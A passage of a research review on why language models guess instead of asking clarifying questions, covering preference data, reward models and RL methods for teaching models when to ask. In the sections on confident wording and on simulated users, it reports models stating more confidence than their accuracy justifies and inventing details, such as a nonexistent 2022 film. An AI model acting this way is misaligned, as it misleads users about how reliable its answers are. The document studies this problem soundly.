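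Training only on the facts a model knows best may also reduce its accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall accuracy by training on MaybeKnown facts rather than HighlyKnown ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that the small Qwen model was about 4% to 5% accurate on WeaklyKnown facts after training only on HighlyKnown ones, compared with about 14% when the data also included unknown facts. Recall Rewrite's threshold is looser than HighlyKnown, which may limit this loss.

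### Unknown facts and unclear requests

When a training example involves a fact the model doesn't know or an unclear request, the reply contains information that the model can't get from the request and its own knowledge, so it can only learn to guess. Kang and colleagues' reasoning should apply to both cases. By that reasoning, the model's default response to unclear requests will be whatever the training data pairs with them, whether confident answers or clarifying questions. But to learn when to ask, the model must be able to tell which requests are unclear. Otherwise it might ask at random, like the copy that learned to say "I don't know" at random.

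Questions about facts a model doesn't know are easy to confuse with ambiguous questions. Gekhman and colleagues' example of an Unknown fact is "Where is Benedict located?", with the stored answer Hubbard County. That Benedict is in Minnesota, but there are others in Nebraska, North Dakota and Maryland. The model's answers included Texas and New Mexico, so it may well have been inventing. But the fact would also have been classed as Unknown if the model had reliably answered "Nebraska", even if it also knew about the Benedict in Minnesota. They dropped questions with several stored answers, but this doesn't remove questions about places that share a name. Some of the harm they attribute to unknown facts could therefore come from ambiguous questions, though nobody has counted them.

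If a model already knows when both Giants teams last made the playoffs, training it to answer "When did the Giants last make the playoffs?" with "The 2022 season" teaches it no new fact, so there is little reason to expect the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. The training may only make the model more likely to assume the question is about football. None of these experiments isolated such examples, so they can't show whether training a model to guess what people mean makes it invent facts.

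The right reply differs too, because the user can usually supply what is missing from an unclear request but not an obscure fact. Training a model to answer "I don't know" in both cases would teach it to give up on requests it could answer after asking one clarifying question.

Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning doesn't solve this problem, because it checks whether the model knows a claim, not whether the user asked for it. Recall Rewrite would turn "The 2022 season" into questions that name the New York Giants. If the model knew the date, it would pass, and the reply would stay in the training data even though it doesn't ask which team the user meant.

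## Preference data in which questions lose to answers

Preference data can label a clarifying question as the worse reply, whereas example replies can only leave it out. In UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset from 2023, replies that contain a question lose more often than they win. A model trained on it asked for clarification no less often than before, but its questions matched people's questions less closely.

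### What developers want models to do

Chatbot companies don't want their models to answer every unclear request with a guess. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a published description of how they should behave. The first version's defaults included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*.

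Later versions have more detail. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that can't tell what the user wants should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", and state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". It should assume the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". For example, if someone pastes only an error message, the model should infer that they probably want an explanation.

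Asking matters more when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. If a user seems to have left out a "not", the model should check before it does anything with serious consequences. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. In the recommended reply, the model assumes nonstop flights and a $4,000 budget, lists both with the rest of the plan, and asks for approval before booking anything. But OpenAI doesn't want models to ask for approval of every small step, partly because users might start approving everything out of habit.

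A wrong playoff date is easy to correct, so it seems best to answer the Giants question by stating an assumption or covering both teams. Answering only "The 2022 season" is arguably inadequate, because the user can't see that the model has made an assumption.

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model that gets an ambiguous question should now cover all the possibilities if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. OpenAI also warns in the new version against a model that "privately decides what someone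 'really' wants".

Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document for its own models, that the text "plays a crucial role in our training process", but that Claude may not always behave as it describes. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may not always follow the Model Spec. One possible reason for such gaps is that the people or models comparing replies during training favor something other than what the guidance recommends.

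### How often questions win

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) searched two public datasets for assistant replies that contained a question. In UltraChat, a set of conversations for SFT, 11.83% of the samples had one. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset judged by a model, questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones.

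The difference is too large to be chance. Shaikh and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 484, which implies that they compared about 62,000 pairs. But the preference is modest. Every pair has one preferred and one rejected reply, so the two percentages mean that a reply with a question was preferred about 43% of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, a 43% chance of being preferred corresponds to a score about 0.3 below the other reply's. The true disadvantage is somewhat larger, because in some pairs both replies contain a question, and one of them has to be preferred.

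Shaikh and colleagues report that 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones in UltraFeedback contain questions, which would make the share of all replies about 16%. They also give 18.35% as the share for the whole dataset, so one of the published figures must be wrong or mislabeled.

The count also includes every reply that contains a question, even a quiz the user requested or a closing offer such as "Would you like to know more?" A judge who marks down that offer may not object to a clarifying question such as "Which team do you mean?" Replies with questions may also lose for other reasons. If weaker models ask more questions, for example, those replies would lose because they are worse in general. A better count would include only pairs where the request was ambiguous and one reply asked what the user meant while the other guessed.

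Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way people collect preferences. Judges who compare single replies can agree that a good reply is accurate, relevant and clear, and an immediate answer does well by those standards. The benefit of a clarifying question comes only later in the conversation.

### Testing when a model asks

To see what such data do to a model, Shaikh and colleagues used conversations in which people often have good reason to check what someone means. They took 100 conversations from each of three sets: English lessons in a chatroom, attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity, and conversations in which a crowd worker, trained with a short tutorial, supports a person with a personal problem. For each message the human teacher, persuader or supporter had written, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message instead.

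GPT-4 then sorted the human and model messages into clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgments such as "I see", and everything else. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, while a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. A rough test is to put "OK" in front of the question, which sounds natural with a follow-up ("OK, are you happy about the new position?") but odd with a clarifying question ("OK, do you mean your family or people in general?").

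In one of the support conversations, a person wrote that their partner had cheated on them and that they had ended the relationship. The human supporter restated this as a recent breakup and asked if that was right. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, expressed sympathy and continued without checking its understanding.

GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in the support conversations, where human supporters asked them in 3.05% of their messages. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked them in 0.57% of messages and the teachers in 3.77%. An OpenAI model made with an older training method asked follow-up questions in 29% of messages, close to the supporters' 28%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked them in 11% and 12%. This suggested that newer training methods had made questions rarer, but OpenAI doesn't release enough about its training for anyone to test that.

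### Training on UltraChat and UltraFeedback

Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained a model themselves. They gave Mistral 7B, an open model, three passes of SFT on UltraChat, saving ten copies at even intervals. They then gave the copy that agreed best with the human supporters three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback, saving another ten. They tested every copy on the support conversations.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Suppose the human asks for clarification in a share h of the messages, the model in a share m, and both in a share b. Then

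κ = 2(b − hm) / (h + m − 2hm)

Kappa is 1 if the two always ask in response to the same messages and 0 if their questions coincide only as often as they would by chance. A simple percentage would be misleading, because two people who each asked at random in response to 3% of messages would still agree on about 94% of them, almost always because neither asked.

Agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell over the course of DPO. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and kappa was −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

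A correlation of −0.78 means that the decline was fairly steady. The table shows how large it was, along with results for a second model, Llama 7B. Other researchers had trained one version of that model with DPO and another with PPO, a common RL method, using preferences from people rather than from another model. The last column is an estimate from the formula for kappa, with h set to the supporters' 3.05%.

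| Model | Messages with a clarifying question | κ × 100 | Share of these questions asked where the supporter also asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SFT | 0.47% | 12.4 | 49% |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 0.93% | 9.8 | 24% |
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 3.01% | 14.5 | 17% |
| Llama, SFT | 2.24% | 14.4 | 20% |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 5.2 | 9% |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 2.58% | 6.5 | 10% |

Mistral asked for clarification about twice as often after DPO, although the difference is within the margin of error. By the estimate, it still asked in about as many of the places where the supporters had asked, and the additional questions came elsewhere, which alone would account for its lower kappa. Llama's rate hardly changed with DPO and rose slightly with PPO, but the share of its questions that came where the supporters had asked fell by half.

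These results rest on very few questions. The conversations contain at most about 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral asked for clarification no more than about five times before DPO and ten times after it. Two or three of its questions matched the supporters' in each case. The margins of error on both its kappa values include zero. The correlation uses ten copies from a single training run, each built on the last, so they provide less evidence than ten separate runs would. Shaikh and colleagues started DPO from the SFT copy with the best agreement. If that agreement was partly due to luck, some decline was likely whatever the data contained.

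It also isn't clear that a model should ask exactly where the supporters did. To find out how well people agree, Shaikh and colleagues had two therapists or counselors write the next message at 50 points in the conversations. Their kappa for clarifying questions was 48, far above any model's, but they wrote only four such questions between them.

The evidence is somewhat better for follow-up questions, which are more common. With DPO, they fell from 20% to 16% of Mistral's messages, a borderline result, and from 15% to 11% of Llama's. One would expect a drop from data in which questions tend to lose.

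If models copy the proportions in their training data, SFT on data with few questions should make a model ask less. Llama did ask for clarification less often after SFT (2.24%) than before it (3.01%), a larger drop than DPO caused. However, these figures have no published margins of error, and the Mistral experiment can't confirm the drop because its table doesn't include the model before fine-tuning.

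These experiments only partly support the second link in the hypothesis, that a model trained on such data learns to answer instead of asking. Preference training seems to have made models worse at choosing when to ask for clarification, but it didn't clearly make them ask less. The experiments also don't show that the losing questions were responsible. UltraFeedback's preferred replies may differ from its rejected ones in length, tone and much else, and any of these differences could have changed how the model talks to a person in distress. To isolate the effect of the losing questions, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on UltraFeedback as it is and another on a version in which questions win as often as they lose.

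The experiments did not test whether models make things up. The classifier recorded whether a message contained a question, not whether its statements were true, and emotional support involves few facts to get wrong.

### Telling a model to ask

A developer who can't change the training data could try to fix the problem with instructions. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions to check its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, ask follow-up questions, and acknowledge what the person had said. They also told it not to overdo any of these.

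GPT-3.5 then asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, up from 11%. This was 1.5 times as many as the human supporters asked. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.16% of messages, perhaps a dozen in all, but their kappa was −1.65 on the table's scale, significantly worse than chance. The formula gives this value when b is zero, so apparently GPT-3.5 asked none of them where a supporter had asked one.

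An instruction can therefore make a model ask more questions without helping it recognize when one is needed. One of the coding agents in *Ambig-SWE* had the same problem, but Claude Sonnet 4 asked mostly about the incomplete requests. The misplaced questions may be a weakness of particular models, and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

### What users do after a guess

Real conversations show some of what judges miss when they see only one reply. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes chats between people and OpenAI models from the public WildChat dataset and Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled the messages.

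Users of the chatbots had to correct a misunderstanding or reword their request in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% when the assistant was a person. These turns were more common right after another such turn. In WildChat, they made up 12% of users' opening turns but 30% of the turns that followed one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Also, 10.7% of WildChat sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request that the same user had made within the previous half hour.

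The models asked users for clarification in about 2% of their turns, while users asked the models in about 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues therefore describe the models as three times less likely than people to clarify, but the people in that comparison are users, who have a different role. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns. Their tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that 2% is enough for a chatbot, but the logs don't show that models ask less often than a person in their position would.

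The models and the human assistants differed more clearly in how much they wrote. In 45% of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, such as a plan for a story as well as the story. The human assistants did this in 5% of turns. Some of the extra text may be a substitute for asking, since a longer reply is more likely to contain what the user meant. A judge who compares single replies may reward that, because the comparison leaves out the user's time and later corrections.

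The logs can't show that guessing caused the corrections. A user may reword a request because the model misread it, made a factual error, or gave a good answer to something the user no longer wants. People who write vague first messages may keep writing vague ones, and problems would then continue whatever the model did.

### Predicting which requests need a question

Shaikh and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat conversations to predict from a user's message, without seeing the reply, whether the user's next message would correct something, seek clarification, ask for more, or do none of these. The model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51.

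They used the forecasts to choose 1,740 WildChat requests for a benchmark called RIFTS. A model gets credit for asking a clarifying question if the forecaster predicted a correction or a need for clarification, for asking a follow-up question if it predicted that the user would want more, and for asking neither if it predicted none of these. Seven models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing among the three at random, because they almost never asked anything. The models were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of the rest.

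A model can answer some requests well without asking the clarifying question that RIFTS marks as needed. "I need to remove a heart" clearly needs a question, because the user could mean a shape in an image, a playing card or an organ. But RIFTS also marks "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing one, and a model could answer that well by listing the common causes. RIFTS categorizes requests by predicting what the user would do next, and people ask for more detail after good answers too. The forecaster also learned from users' reactions to particular OpenAI models, so its predictions may reflect those models' weaknesses as well as the vagueness of the requests.

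The forecaster can also decide when a model should ask. Shaikh and colleagues had it flag the requests that seemed to need a question, and only flagged requests included an instruction to ask one. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 54%, more than twice the average for the seven models. GPT-3.5's misplaced questions had come from a general instruction that left the timing to the model, so it may help to have a separate system decide when to ask. The score probably overstates the benefit, because a similar forecaster, trained on different conversations, had chosen the test requests and set the expected response for each. The test also checked only whether the reply contained the right kind of question, not whether users got what they wanted.

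Shaikh and colleagues suggest using the forecaster as a reward model, so that training would favor replies that suit what users do next. Schemes that label a reply after a second turn have a similar aim. Shaikh and colleagues also point to a cause that changing the preference data might not remove. Even before instruction training, models tend to treat text as an instruction to carry out, probably because the web contains so many how-to articles.

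### Confident wording

Preference data may also encourage confabulation more directly, if judges favor replies that sound sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
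| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few judgments, chance could explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the one between "not sure" and "certain".

Relying less on an answer that comes with a warning is reasonable, so these results don't show that people are biased. But the same habit does harm if judges carry it into rating replies. They would then rate an honest "I'm not sure, maybe it's 2022" below "I am certain it's 2022", even when the model has no better evidence for the second reply. They might rate a clarifying question even lower, because it gives them no answer to rely on.

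*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models used in PPO tend to give higher scores to replies that state high confidence, regardless of quality. Language models trained with them then state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, reward models could also overrate statements about unfamiliar things, so a made-up answer stated confidently might score too high for both reasons.

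*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two remedies. One adds explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data to teach it to match stated confidence to the quality of the reply. The other adjusts each reward during RL based on how far it is from a running average of earlier rewards. Both reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and the trained models performed about as well as those trained with standard PPO.

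This bias doesn't depend on ambiguity. A reward model that gives confident answers higher scores could rate an invented attendance figure above "I don't know" on a clear question, and "The 2022 season" above "Which team do you mean?" on an ambiguous one. Guessing what users mean and making up facts would then both become more common, without either causing the other. A developer could separate the two effects by changing the labels only on pairs that rank a guess above a clarifying question, then testing whether the model invents fewer answers to clear but obscure questions.

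## Scoring a clarifying question by the answer it leads to

A clarifying question helps only in later turns, so several teams have trained models with scores that count those turns. These models ask much more often and are more likely to end up giving the answer the user wanted. They are less good at choosing when to ask. Most of the results also come from simulated users, who are easier to deal with than people.

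### One question, three users

Zhang and colleagues begin with the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, Google's Gemini answered with the American football quarterback Joe Burrow, and neither answer mentioned the other sport.

To label preference data for such questions, Zhang and colleagues play each conversation to its end:

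1. They create one simulated user for every answer that the dataset stores for the question.
2. The model in training writes six clarifying questions, and another copy writes one direct answer.
3. A model that plays the users gets the original question, the clarifying question and the answer a given user wants, and writes that user's reply.
4. A further model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
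5. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with exactly the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users it suits.
6. In each pair, the reply with the higher score becomes the preferred one. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

One test question was "When did the queen become queen of England?" A trained Llama 2 model responded with "Which specific queen are you referring to?"

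| User's reply | Final answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Victoria | 20 June 1837 | 20 June 1837 |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 6 February 1952 | 6 February 1952 |
| Queen Anne | 8 March 1702 | 1 May 1707 |

Under the labeling rule, this clarifying question would score 2/3. A direct answer of "6 February 1952" would suit one user in three, so the clarifying question would score higher. The question arguably deserves full marks, since Anne did become queen of England in March 1702, and the stored date is when she became queen of Great Britain.

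The tie rule keeps the model from asking a question that doesn't improve the score, but the scoring doesn't otherwise penalize the extra turn. The rule also applies when the model doesn't know the answer. If every user gets a wrong date after the clarifying question and the direct answer is wrong too, both score zero, and the label favors the direct answer. "I don't know" isn't among the candidates. Llama 2's direct answers scored only about 21 out of 100, so such ties were probably common. Labels meant to stop a model from guessing what users mean could therefore encourage it to make up facts.

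The method also assigns one user to each stored answer, however few people would want that answer. If 95% of people who asked about the Giants meant the football team, the labels would still weight the two teams equally, and so would favor asking more often than is worthwhile.

### Results for three base models

Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma on the same set of requests, with either the stored answers or clarifying questions written by GPT-4 as the replies. They tested the models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 playing the users. The table shows the F1 between the final answers and the ones the users wanted.

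| Training | Asks | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers | Never | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT on clarifying questions | Always | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with an ordinary reward model | Always | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then DPO with final-answer labels | Always | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| SFT on both kinds of reply | 12%, 40%, 43% | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
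| SFT on both, then DPO with final-answer labels | 56%, 57%, 61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The first two rows come close to the experiment needed to test the second link in the hypothesis, because they compare copies of the same model trained on different replies to the same requests. Whether a model asked a clarifying question depended entirely on which replies it had learned from. But the contrast is extreme and the test questions resembled the training ones, so the comparison doesn't show how a small share of such examples would change a general assistant.

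A model can ask clarifying questions more or less often than they appear in its training data. In the fifth row, about 31% of the training examples were clarifying questions. Llama 2 asked far less often than that, and the other two models asked more often.

The ordinary reward model was Starling, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Using it to rank the clarifying questions changed F1 by +2.4 points for Llama 2, −0.6 for Llama 3 and +0.7 for Gemma. Labels based on the final answer added 5.0 to 6.9 points. So a reward model trained on single replies seems poor at telling useful clarifying questions from useless ones.

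In that comparison, however, Starling only ranked clarifying questions against each other. Zhang and colleagues never had it rank a question against an answer, so they didn't test whether one-turn labels make models less likely to ask. They only "speculate" that these labels are the cause.

### Hints from a user who knows the answer

Asking helped on clear questions as much as on ambiguous ones. Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 to 38.3 on the questions that AmbigQA labels clear and from 16.8 to 28.2 on the ambiguous ones. Learning what the user meant can't explain most of the gain on clear questions, though some of them may be ambiguous despite the label. The models that asked also passed the user's reply to a separately trained model for the final answer, which may have helped.

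Another likely reason is that the simulated user knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained it, but smaller hints got through. When asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, the model trained to give direct answers named only Kailash Satyarthi. The model trained to ask replied, "Which individual or organization won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014?", which repeats the question. The simulated user answered, "The individuals who won", and the plural may have been enough to hint at more than one winner. The final answer then included Malala Yousafzai as well.

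A clarifying question can also contain made-up information. When the user asked about the release date of the *Sea of Monsters* film, the model asked whether they meant the one from 2013 or the one from 2022, but there was no 2022 film. The simulated user chose 2013, and the model gave the correct date, August 7, 2013. A person asking when the film came out might not have known the year. Under the labeling rule, this question would still rank above the direct answer, which was wrong.

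### Choosing when to ask

The mixed model, which can either ask or answer, is closer to what a chatbot needs. For Llama 2, it took 1.56 turns on average and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 21.1 for always answering and 32.8 for always asking. Most of its gain over always answering came from asking more often, rather than from choosing the right requests to ask about. When Zhang and colleagues kept the share of questions the same but chose at random which requests got one, F1 was 23.4.

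The model's decisions matched AmbigQA's ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the random choice. About 60% of the test questions are ambiguous, so always asking would have matched the labels more often. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to decide when to ask. Its decisions matched the labels 59.0% of the time, but F1 fell slightly, to 23.9.

Their explanation is that the mixed model learned to ask where asking helped it, not where people saw ambiguity. That is reasonable if its only choices are to ask or answer, but a better system could also admit that it doesn't know.

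### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use RL with a reward that splits the problem into two parts. Their method, CIGAsk, adds up three scores:

reward = answer score + 0.3 × information gain + bonus

The answer score compares the final answer with the correct one. The information gain measures how much the user's reply helped:

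gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the measure stays the same as training changes the model. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is about 1.39 and adds about 0.42 to the reward. The bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous or clear. The model gets 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets nothing for answering one directly.

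The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. One example is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", where the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information and answered 131,028, a figure that combined the two years. This was worse than picking the wrong year, because the answer is wrong under any reading of the question. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct 2019 figure, 73,260.

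Li and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on conversations with clarifying questions, then trained it with different parts of the reward.

| Training | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| RL on the answer score | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| RL on the answer score and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
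| RL on the answer score and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| RL on all three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Scoring only the final answer did little to make the model ask, even though the model could earn that score after asking. One reason may be that the model rarely asked at first, so RL had few questions to reward. Another may be that only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous. The bonus made the largest difference, but it works only if someone has already labeled which requests are ambiguous.

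The full reward also led to many unnecessary questions. If 16% of the test requests were ambiguous, about six in ten of the model's clarifying questions were about clear requests. The same training method produced a better balance with Gemma 2 9B, which asked clarifying questions for 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. F1 fell from 0.795 to about 0.70 when they changed the bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5.

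The asking behavior learned from PACIFIC didn't transfer well to other kinds of questions. On NQ-Open, the model asked for clarification on 9.4% of the questions, although AmbigQA's workers had found several answers for about half of that dataset. Li and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that the model doesn't over-ask, but the model must also have missed many ambiguous questions.

When they trained on AmbigQA's questions instead, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% after SFT to 51.1%. That is surprisingly high, since the Qwen2.5 models that Su and Cardie tested got fewer than 30% of such questions right even when they were worded unambiguously. Hints in the simulated replies may have helped, as they seem to have for Zhang and colleagues, or the scoring may have been more lenient.

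### Imitation and RL in a shopping task

RL doesn't always improve on SFT. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) built a test from shopping conversations in which a customer might ask, "What size is that jacket?" with several jackets in view. The model gets a list of the items the customer could mean. It can name an item or ask up to three questions, each about one attribute, such as brand or price. A correct choice adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question deducts 0.1.

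When two jackets are equally likely, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the right jacket scores 0.9. When there is only one jacket, answering immediately scores 1 and asking first scores 0.9.

For the SFT examples, a program asked about the attribute that would best narrow the list and named an item only when one remained. The program had access to the item the customer meant but never used it to skip questions, so its examples avoid the imitation gap. All three RL methods started from Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on these examples, and the table shows their average scores on 2,483 test conversations.

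| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, no instructions about the task | 0.486 |
| Untrained model told to answer immediately | 0.584 |
| SFT | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 0.918 |
| BACE | 0.940 |

The untrained model ended its reply with a question in about half of the clear cases and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as whether to add an item to the cart.

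GRPO, a common RL method, samples several conversations from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a pointless question in a successful conversation is reinforced as much as a useful one. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model gradually stopped asking second questions, and its reward fell to 0.881. ArCHer estimates the value of each turn separately, but the model trained with it often named an item one question too soon.

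Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, leaves the SFT model unchanged. That model writes one question and one answer, and a small add-on trained with RL chooses between them, based partly on how many items the earlier replies have left open. In nearly every case, the add-on learned to ask while more than one item remained.

These results are weak evidence about RL on harder problems, because there was almost no room to improve after SFT. A model that asked the same number of questions and always chose correctly would score about 0.957. The task also makes it easy to tell when to ask, since the list has only one item whenever the request is clear. If a user typed a question about the Giants, the model would have to come up with the list itself.

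### Rewarding every valid reading

A model can also answer several interpretations of an ambiguous request in its first reply. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata used RL to train models to list up to five interpretations, each with its answer. In one example, a passage about the history of Silesia is followed by the question "What other state ruled it?" The answer could be Greater Moravia, the early Polish state or the Holy Roman Empire.

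When the dataset stores several answers to a question, the question is treated as ambiguous and the reward is recall, the share of stored answers that the reply covers. Listing two of three stored answers scores 2/3. When the dataset stores only one answer, the question is treated as clear and the reward is precision, the share of listed answers that are correct, so a correct answer alongside two unnecessary ones scores 1/3. This method requires data with several answers to each ambiguous question, but no simulated user or example clarifying questions.

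Saparina and Lapata used RL to train Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and Ambrosia, a set of requests to search a database. Clear requests greatly outnumber ambiguous ones in both, so they repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one. They also ran the same training on the original mix. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous requests for which the model found every stored answer, and its precision on clear requests.

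| Training | Abg-CoQA, all answers found | Abg-CoQA, precision when clear | Ambrosia, all answers found | Ambrosia, precision when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, rebalanced data | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| RL, original mix | 15.5 | 82.1 | 9.2 | 81.7 |
| RL, rebalanced data | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

The reward was the same in both RL rows, and only the mix of requests changed. On the original mix, the model learned to give one answer to almost everything, because that earned full marks on most requests. This is some of the clearest evidence that the mix of requests in training affects how a model treats ambiguity. It also shows that a model rewarded for complete answers can still learn to guess if ambiguous requests are rare enough.

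When prompted to list the readings, the larger OpenAI model GPT-5.4 found every answer for only 16.0% of Ambrosia's ambiguous requests, even at its highest reasoning setting. Size and extra reasoning didn't make up for the lack of specific training.

Rewarding recall doesn't penalize extra answers to an ambiguous question, even false ones. On Abg-CoQA, 46.5% of the answers that the RL model listed for ambiguous questions matched none of the stored answers, compared with 29.7% after SFT. Some of these may be valid answers that the annotators missed, but Saparina and Lapata found cases in which the model described a reading correctly and then gave a false answer to it. They argue that listing too many plausible readings is safer than silently choosing one. That seems right for the choice of reading, but it doesn't justify false answers. Reducing the reward for each unsupported answer would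 discourage them.

Listing the possible readings of a question doesn't give a model facts it lacks, either. On AmbigQA, where the model had to answer from memory, F1 on ambiguous questions was 13.6 with RL and 11.2 with SFT.

Saparina and Lapata also compared their lists with clarifying questions. The best version of the system that asked found every answer for 55.3% of Abg-CoQA's ambiguous questions, compared with 61.0% for the list. The comparison favors the list because they hadn't trained any model to ask. Some failures occurred because the simulated users left out valid readings. Real users may also struggle to answer a clarifying question, since someone who hasn't read the passage about Silesia might not know which century to specify.

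### What real people put up with

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each possible reply by simulating the next few turns and averaging the scores of the resulting conversations. Each score combines success at the task, a penalty for long conversations and another model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. A judge of single replies preferred one that gave code immediately, although the code made unrequested changes to the text. Scoring with simulated turns favored a reply that first asked what the user wanted. Real people also tried the trained model.

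Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write a document with help from one of three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or a version they had trained. Compared with the plain model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time workers spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the model with instructions, which one worker criticized for asking "the same questions over and over". Another worker complained about having to repeat information to the trained model.

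So people can like an assistant that asks more, at least when writing something that takes about half an hour. But the workers were paid and had to take at least eight turns, so they couldn't leave after an annoying question. Someone who just wants a playoff date may be less patient. The study also didn't measure how often the assistants stated something false.

Training on coding tasks carried over in part to questions about passages. On Abg-CoQA, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for Llama before training. It also did so on 27.7% of clear questions, up from 9.6%. Participants in the user study didn't judge these unneeded requests, so we don't know whether people would accept them in exchange for a model that catches more ambiguous questions.

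### Training against simulated users

A model learns that asking isn't worth much if the simulated user it trains with gives useless replies. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the user in their main experiment, then tried smaller models. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the results hardly changed. With one of 3 billion, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%. The 3-billion model often gave the wrong information. In one case, it had been given the user's intended meaning, the change from the first quarter to the second, but when the assistant asked which period, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019". In a check of eight conversations, it replied correctly in one, while the 7-billion model did so in all eight.

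Conversely, if the simulator always replies precisely, the model may learn to ask in cases where guessing would be better because real people would reply vaguely.

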